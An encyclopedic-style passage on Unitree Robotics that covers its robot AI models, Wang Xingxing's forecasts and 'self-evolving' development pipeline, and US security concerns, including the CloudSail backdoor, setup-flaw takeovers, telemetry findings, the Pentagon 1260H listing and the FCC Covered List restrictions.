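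UnifoLM-VLA-0 builds on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba that handles images and text. Its LIBERO score was the highest in a comparison on the project page, but several rivals scored about 97%, so the benchmark no longer separates good models well. Unitree took the rivals' scores from published sources rather than rerunning the tests. The model isn't a pure example of the design Wang criticised, because its training included predicting the effects of actions.

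UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 reduces the computation needed for prediction by leaving out the parts of an image that stay still. When a robot folds a towel, only the towel, the robot and the table underneath change much. Unitree compared images from before and after each movement, compressed the regions that changed into short codes, and trained the model to predict those codes from the current image and the instruction. The model also uses similar codes for the movements of the arms, hands and lower body, and a final component turns these movement codes into smooth commands. The 64 tasks include making a bed and taking out the rubbish.

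Some of the publicity exaggerated what Unitree had shown. 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Unitree's companion reasoning model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 82 to 69 on Where2Place. That test measures how well a model judges where objects can go, and a model can pass it without moving anything. Phoenix noted that the scores came from different sources and test settings, and that Unitree had tried all 64 tasks only on its own G1.

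Wang said in 2024 that if Unitree developed a general robot model, it "definitely won't be open source". The company has since reversed this policy and announced WLA-1.0 as fully open source, according to 第一财经's *宇树科技开源UnifoLM-WLA-1.0具身基座模型* (2026). On 14 September, however, developers were still waiting for the base model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for adapting the model.

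Independent tests of the UnifoLM models are hard to find. Outside developers took an early interest, with 581 GitHub users bookmarking the WMA-0 code within three weeks, according to ecosyste.ms. Researchers also use Unitree's robots and data. *VioLA* (2026), for example, trained its model partly on a Unitree dataset and tested it on a G1. This shows that Unitree's data is useful to others, but it doesn't show how well Unitree's own models work.

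Unitree's most dramatic AI demonstration also involved little manipulation. In a 38-second video from September 2026, a G1 blocks a human fighter's punches and hits back. Unitree says a world model called UnifoLM-X2-1.0 controls the robot. Fighting this way requires fast reactions and good balance, but the robot doesn't have to pick anything up.

JPMorgan analysts wrote in autumn 2026 that Unitree had to prove it could create value in AI as the industry's profits moved from robots' bodies to their "brains". Rizhao News's *宇树科技王兴兴：行业竞争惨烈，害怕浪费每一天* (2026) reported this doubt and Wang's reply to people who see Unitree as a hardware company. He said he and the company had shown good foresight in AI, and recalled that people had attacked him for his remarks about VLA models. Unitree is still developing both VLA and world-model systems, and Wang plans to work with outside AI companies.

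### "Self-evolving" robots

In August 2026 Wang described a faster way to develop robots, which he calls self-evolution. People set the rules and limits and provide the tools. An AI agent then searches research papers and open-source projects, writes control code for a robot and tests it in simulation. If the code works there, the system tries it on a real machine. AI models and engineers score the result, and the agent uses their scores to write a better version.

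The "self-evolving" AI Wang describes is automated development of software for robots. The robots would not rewrite themselves while working. He expects the system to improve as general AI models improve, to combine simulated, real and human data, and to build a library of skills that engineers can reuse. China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) reported that success could shorten development cycles.

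General AI models can already control a robot arm in simple tasks. In a test described by 中金在线's *7项评测领先开源模型，宇树科技开源具身基座模型让人形机器人“理解世界”* (2026), GPT-6 Astra put blocks into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 8. It is less clear that Wang's method would solve the problem of the last few millimetres, because simulation is least reliable for contact between objects, and tests on real robots take time, however quickly an agent writes the code. Wang presented the system as work in progress at Unitree and gave no results.

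### The "ChatGPT moment"

Wang uses "ChatGPT moment" to mean the point at which a robot can do about 80% of what people ask in a largely unfamiliar place. He told Campbell that companies could then gradually introduce robots on a large scale. He did not specify who would choose the tasks or how long the robot could take, so companies could disagree about whether a robot had reached that point.

| Date | Event predicted | Forecast | Implied years |
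|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | A fairly general AI model for robots | By the end of 2025, but perhaps 3–5 years | 2025, or 2027–2029 |
| August 2025, People's Daily | "Notable progress" towards mass adoption | 3–5 years | 2028–2030 |
| August 2025, World Robot Conference | "ChatGPT moment" | 2–3 years at the fastest, perhaps 3–5 at the slowest, no more than ten | 2027–2035 |
| July 2026 | "ChatGPT moment" | Two to 10 years | 2028–2036 |
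| August 2026 | "ChatGPT moment" | 2–3 years at the fastest, 5–10 at the slowest | 2028–2036 |
| October 2026 | "ChatGPT moment" | Very likely in 1–2 or 2–3 years | 2027–2029 |

The 2024 forecast was probably too optimistic. By the end of 2025 companies had released models that could do many tasks, but in August 2026 Wang still described poor generalisation as the main obstacle. He had allowed for a delay, saying that breakthroughs depended partly on luck.

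Wang's forecasts for the "ChatGPT moment" changed less than some reports suggest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, saw the August 2026 forecast as a retreat from a five-year limit. KrASIA's account of the 2025 remarks also includes the ten-year limit, so Wang may only have put more emphasis on the slow case. The larger change came in October, when he gave a short range and did not mention a slow case.

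His evidence for the October forecast was thin. He said that leading AI models had broken through in the digital world and that physical AI was showing signs of doing the same. He was speaking at a conference for Unitree's business partners, who had reason to welcome a forecast of fast progress. A month earlier he had said that model design and data collection methods were much clearer than in previous years, according to 金融界's *宇树科技开源人形机器人基础模型，可驱动机器人完成64项全身移动和桌面操作任务* (2026). In 2025 his example of rapid progress was that Unitree's robots had learned to fight within months, when he had expected it to take at least a year or two. That was progress in movement, which is weak evidence for when a robot will be able to tidy a room.

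### Jobs, homes and safety

Wang expects robots to take over hard and dangerous work. At an investor meeting in August 2026, he presented them as an answer to labour shortages and an ageing population (Yin, 2026, *Unitree’s Wang Xingxing says robot firm will explore broader range of product*). In 2024 he imagined a long-term future in which governments would use tens of thousands of humanoids to build whole cities, housing would be free and nobody would need to work.

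Robots threaten few jobs if they only fill vacancies, but most people would be left without wages if robots ran the whole economy. Campbell objects that the owners of the robots could take most of the gains while governments struggled to support everyone else. Wang answers that change will be gradual, and that companies can move robots to other fields if they perform badly or people dislike them. This doesn't settle who would own the robots or how people without wages would pay for anything besides housing. A company that had saved money by replacing its workers would also have little reason to remove the robots.

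Wang told Dou in 2025 that he expected notable progress within three to five years, but that robots would take longer to reach homes because of ethical and safety concerns. By July 2026 he thought that within ten years every household might have a small robot to do the laundry, grill a steak and give basic care to someone ill. He doesn't think every robot should look human. In 2024 he said that construction and mining did not require a human shape, and that owners might feel uncomfortable making a humanoid do unpleasant work, as if they owned a slave.

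He has said less about accidents and misuse. In 2024 he warned that governments would need rules to stop microscopic robots from multiplying out of control, but such machines do not exist. Household robots raise more immediate dangers, including hacking. Wang told Campbell that everything would remain "well within controllable boundaries". Yet his 80% test measures only how many tasks a robot completes, so a robot could pass it and still spill boiling water on someone while failing a task.

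## US security concerns and the restrictions that followed

American officials and lawmakers claim that Unitree serves the Chinese military, that its robots leak data and outsiders can take control of them, and that relying on Chinese robots would leave the United States vulnerable. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

### Military ties

The fullest public statement of the military concerns about Unitree is a letter that the House Select Committee on China (2025) sent on 6 May 2025 to the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment. All 24 members, Republicans and Democrats, signed it. They wrote that Unitree had "well-documented ties" to institutions affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They cited sources ranging from public tender records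 to social media posts.

| Claim in the letter | Source cited | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Police in Tianjin bought Unitree quadrupeds | Tender and contract notices, 2021 | Strong, but for police use only |
| Two universities known for weapons research, Beihang and North University of China, bought Unitree robots | Tender results, 2021 and 2022 | Moderate for the sales (the title of the Beihang notice mentions only force-feedback gloves), weak for a military purpose |
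| A Unitree robot carried a rifle in a Chinese-Cambodian exercise in 2024 | The Guardian | Strong for use by the PLA, weak for Unitree's involvement |
| Unitree is central to China's AI expansion | An article from a Chinese military university | Evidence of military interest, not of cooperation |
| Unitree is based in a "military-civil fusion" zone | Local government web pages | Weak, since other firms in the zone share the address |
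| The B2 quadruped has military-grade thermal imaging and can carry 240 kg | A post on the news app Toutiao | Weak |
| Unitree has a partnership with Jianshe, which helped develop the PLA's "Machine Wolf" | A WeChat post and an article with "Speculation" in its title | Very weak |

The Jianshe claim, if true, would be the most damaging because it would tie Unitree directly to a military supplier. The lawmakers stated it as fact. The B2 figure is also doubtful, since Unitree's prospectus gives a walking load of over 40 kg, although a robot can support more when standing still. The lawmakers also cited state funding and Wang's seat at Xi's symposium, but neither is evidence of military work.

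The best evidence is that Chinese soldiers have used the robots. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reported that state television had shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying PLA troops on an exercise. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that an armed version of another model, the AS2-W, appeared in military drills weeks before Unitree unveiled the product. The second report needs confirmation, but if it is right, it matters more than the earlier footage, because the army could hardly have bought an unreleased robot from an ordinary dealer. The PLA wants more such machines. *From Dance Floor to War* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported that two days after the World Humanoid Robot Games ended in August 2026, the PLA's official newspaper urged researchers to move the technology faster from laboratories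 to military training grounds.

Unitree has said that it does not sell robots to the Chinese military. In October 2022 it signed a public pledge with Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics. The six companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' intended uses "when possible". The pledge has no means of enforcement. Unitree sells more than a third of its products through distributors, so the military could have bought its robots indirectly even if Unitree's statement is true.

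Buyers can arm a robot without the manufacturer's help. In their own footnotes, the lawmakers cite the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower, as an example of an American firm reselling a Unitree machine. They also cite two US Army waivers for buying Unitree robots, one from 2023 for two Go1s and one from 2024 for a Go2. If selling to a university that does weapons research makes Unitree a military supplier, so does selling to the US Army.

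A former defence technology official and three leading researchers told Martina that Unitree had based its most successful robot dogs on work funded by the Army Research Laboratory and other US military programmes. Their account supports the anonymous roboticist's claim that XDog drew on American research. One of the researchers, Gavin Kenneally, said the Army-funded project became "basically, the first Unitree robot that had any kind of scale". Kenneally has a commercial interest in this account because he co-founded Ghost Robotics, an American competitor, but he is not its only source.

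Public evidence suggests that the PLA uses Unitree robots and wants better ones, but there is no good public evidence that Unitree designs robots for the PLA. This difference may matter less to American officials than to the company, because the officials doubt that a Chinese firm could refuse a request from the PLA.

### Remote access and data collection

The security concerns are based on tests of actual robots. In March 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 came with a remote-access service called CloudSail, which connected the robot to a server by default and without the owner's knowledge. Anyone with the service's access key could apparently log in to a connected robot and watch through its camera. The researchers identified 1,900 such robots. They acknowledged that remote-access services have many legitimate uses, but called this one a backdoor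 because owners had not agreed to it.

This was a serious security failure, but it doesn't prove that anyone intended to spy. A maintenance tool that engineers neglected to disclose would look much the same from outside. Unitree replied that the Go1 was a discontinued model and that hackers had obtained the key to a third-party service. It said it had changed the key and then shut down the service, and that later models were not affected. The House committee nevertheless described the finding in terms of "Unitree robots" in general.

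The second set of findings, from September 2025, did concern current models. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) described a flaw in the way Unitree robots connect to Wi-Fi during setup. Someone within Bluetooth range could use it to take full control of a G1, and the H1, R1, Go2 and B2 had the same flaw. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of 130 publications, reported that such an attack could also spread from one robot to another. At the end of September 2025, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them to customers.

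The G1 researchers also recorded ten minutes of the robot's telemetry, the data about its own state that it sends to remote servers. They read the messages before the robot encrypted them and found battery voltages, temperatures, joint positions, the robot's orientation, its processor load and a list of running programs. The robot sent this data to servers in China without notifying the user.

The recorded messages did not include sound or video. The researchers found software in the G1 that captures both and could stream them, but acknowledged that their limited inspection had not confirmed that recordings left the robot. The abstract of the longer report on the same work, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), lists "audio, visual, spatial, and actuator data" among the information that the robot transmits, without this caveat.

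The published data rates are confusing too. A 4.6-kilobyte message every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits per second, yet both papers give 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection, which is more than 8,000 times as much. The longer report also gives the total sent to the main server in ten minutes, 187,378 bytes. That works out at about 2,500 bits per second:

187,378 bytes × 8 ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 2,500 bits per second

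At 1.03 megabits per second, the robot would have sent about 77 million bytes. Mayoral-Vilches doesn't reconcile these numbers, but he calls the 1.03-megabit figure a "delivery rate". Linux networking tools use this term for the speed at which data moves during a burst, so the robot may have sent small messages over a fast connection. Even 2,500 bits per second is about 20 times what the periodic reports require, and the extra traffic remains unexplained.

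That rate is too low for continuous video or an ordinary voice call on that connection. The G1 could still have sent recordings by another route, since it had a separate connection for its voice chat. A ten-minute test also cannot show what a robot would do if someone sent it a command.

Mayoral-Vilches called the G1 a "trojan horse" but also rated its security B+ and described its protections as probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot. Part of that praise is hard to accept, because he credited the G1 with having no secrets built into its software but also found an encryption key that was identical in every G1. He works for Alias Robotics, which develops the AI security tools he recommends as a defence, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

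Other manufacturers' robots have had security flaws too. Sabouri's survey covers published weaknesses in several machines, including those from Ghost Robotics. But Boston Dynamics gives each Spot quadruped its own cryptographic key, whereas Unitree has used the same credentials across whole fleets. An attacker who breaks into one Unitree robot may therefore learn how to break into many others.

The lawmakers also objected that Unitree, under its privacy policy, stores user data in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. A software patch cannot solve this problem. An owner can put the robot on an isolated network, as Mayoral-Vilches recommends for sensitive sites, but would lose some of its functions.

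### Dependence on Chinese robots

The supply argument is mostly about the future. Unitree's humanoids go mainly to laboratories and schools, so losing them now would slow American research without stopping many factories. But if humanoids became common in industry, a supplier could do much more damage by refusing to provide parts or updates.

There is a precedent in the power inverter industry. After a dispute with a distributor, a foreign manufacturer remotely disabled inverters it had already sold, according to *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*, an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The US government cited the episode when it restricted inverters on the same day as robots. Its case for restricting robots also covered Chinese lidar and Chinese technology inside American humanoids.

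The US Army's waivers offer some support for the argument, because the Army justified them by saying it could not get a suitable American product. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI strategy institute, draws the opposite conclusion. In *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, Ma (2026) reports his view that keeping out advanced, inexpensive robots could raise costs and slow American research. Both views could be right, because a restriction could hurt American laboratories now and still help American manufacturers in ten years.

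### The Pentagon's list

In *Trojan Horse Tech* (2025), the House Select Committee on China called for three designations: the Pentagon's 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, the FCC's Covered List of equipment it considers an unacceptable security risk, and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

The Pentagon put Unitree on its 1260H list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, along with Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and other large companies. It had published a similar list in February and withdrawn it without explanation. The legal definition is broad. It includes firms that the armed forces own or control, firms with an indirect affiliation, and contributors to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users.

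The listing restricts Pentagon purchases from Unitree, but universities, police forces and private customers can still buy its products. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* explains that since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027 the ban also covers buying their goods through other suppliers, but not buying products that merely contain their components.

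The indirect effects could be larger. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute sees the list as a warning to universities about which companies may face further restrictions (The Wire China, 2026). A 2025 law also requires the president to report on whether companies on the list belong on a separate Treasury list, which would bar Americans from trading their shares. Such a ban would matter to Unitree, which is now publicly traded.

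Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China that the reasons for adding and removing companies were "quite ambiguous". In August 2026, an appeals court raised a similar problem in a case brought by the drone maker DJI. It partly overturned a ruling for the Pentagon because the government had given no public rationale, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*. The lower court must now reconsider whether DJI belongs on the list. The judges faulted it for relying only on unclassified evidence, Chu (2026) reported in *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI’s Pentagon listing*.

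The ruling could help Unitree if the company challenged its own listing, but it is also a reason for caution about the public case. The Pentagon may have classified evidence about Unitree that is stronger than the committee's letter, or it may have none.

### The ban on new models

A June 2026 bill addressed robots more directly. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, introduced the *GUARD Act of 2026* with Jay Obernolte and Jennifer McClellan, and the House referred it to its Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would give a national security agency one year to decide whether humanoid and quadruped robots from countries of concern, including China, pose an unacceptable risk. If the agency made no decision, the FCC would have to put them all on the Covered List.

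Federal agencies acted before Congress did. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List, after a group of agencies convened by the White House judged them a risk to supply chains and cybersecurity. The law required the FCC to add the devices once it received that judgment, and the FCC did not assess the risk itself. Covered devices cannot get the authorisation they generally need to be imported or sold in the United States.

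The entry applies to robots that move on the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), operate at a distance from a person, and have sensors, a network connection and control software. It excludes fixed industrial arms, medical devices, drones and road vehicles. It classifies robots by where they are made and does not name Unitree or China. To count as American, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must generally make up more than 65% of its component costs. The entry therefore also covers robots that American companies build abroad.

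However, the evidence behind the entry is mostly about China. Squire Patton Boggs notes that it includes a flaw that let attackers take over humanoids and spread to others nearby, and a backdoor preinstalled in quadrupeds. Both descriptions closely match the research on Unitree's robots. Reuters, as cited by Ma, also reported that the government was expected to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers.

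The effect on a particular robot depends mainly on whether the FCC authorised the model before 28 July:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Using a robot already bought | Allowed |
| Importing and selling a model authorised earlier | Allowed |
| Updating the software of such a model | Allowed until at least 1 January 2029 |
| Changing its hardware | Requires a waiver |
| Selling a new foreign-made model | Requires conditional approval from the Pentagon |

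An applicant for conditional approval must disclose its owners, suppliers and any foreign government influence, and present a plan for manufacturing in the United States. Applications are due by 1 January 2028, but the Pentagon has no deadline for answering them. Unitree may apply, but it would need a favourable decision from the Pentagon, which has just designated it a Chinese military company.

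In October 2026 the FCC allowed hardware changes to an already authorised robot for the first time, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. New restrictions on components took effect the same month, but they apply only to parts from companies named on the Covered List, such as Huawei, so they do not cover Unitree's parts.

The entry addresses the three American concerns unevenly. It limits future dependence on Chinese robots but does not remove those already in use, including any whose owners never installed the security fixes. It also restricts robots according to where they are made, regardless of how secure they are. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu contrasts this with European rules that, from January 2027, require independent assessment of certain machines whose safety functions use machine learning. However, a technical assessment could not determine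 whether Chinese law might later force a company to hand over data.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have acted on the committee's third request. An Entity List designation could hurt Unitree by restricting its access to American technology, such as the Nvidia hardware in the AS2-W.

### Replies from Beijing and Unitree

China's foreign ministry called the 1260H list discriminatory and accused the United States of stretching the definition of national security too far. After the FCC decision, Beijing also accused the United States of protectionism, according to Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The commerce ministry argued that the supposedly neutral rule discriminated against Chinese companies in practice, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States did not withdraw it. The reported plan to exempt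 suppliers from other countries supports the charge of discrimination, although American officials would answer that suppliers from allied countries pose less risk.

Three days after the FCC decision, Unitree told investors in an updated prospectus that the G1, H2, R1, Go2, B2 and A2 already had authorisation and would stay on sale. It warned that new models might not reach the American market, and that the FCC could later withdraw existing authorisations. The prospectus gave the US share of revenue as 13.3% in the latest reporting period, so the 18% that Gordon reported probably refers to an earlier period.

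The rule was still in force on 10 November, when the Huxiu commentary appeared. Its author expected only small losses in the short term, but thought Unitree could lose its place in American research if laboratories could not buy its new models. The laboratories would then develop their software and tests on other companies' robots. Squire Patton Boggs considered a lawsuit against the rule unlikely to succeed because of how Congress wrote the law and because the decision concerns national security.
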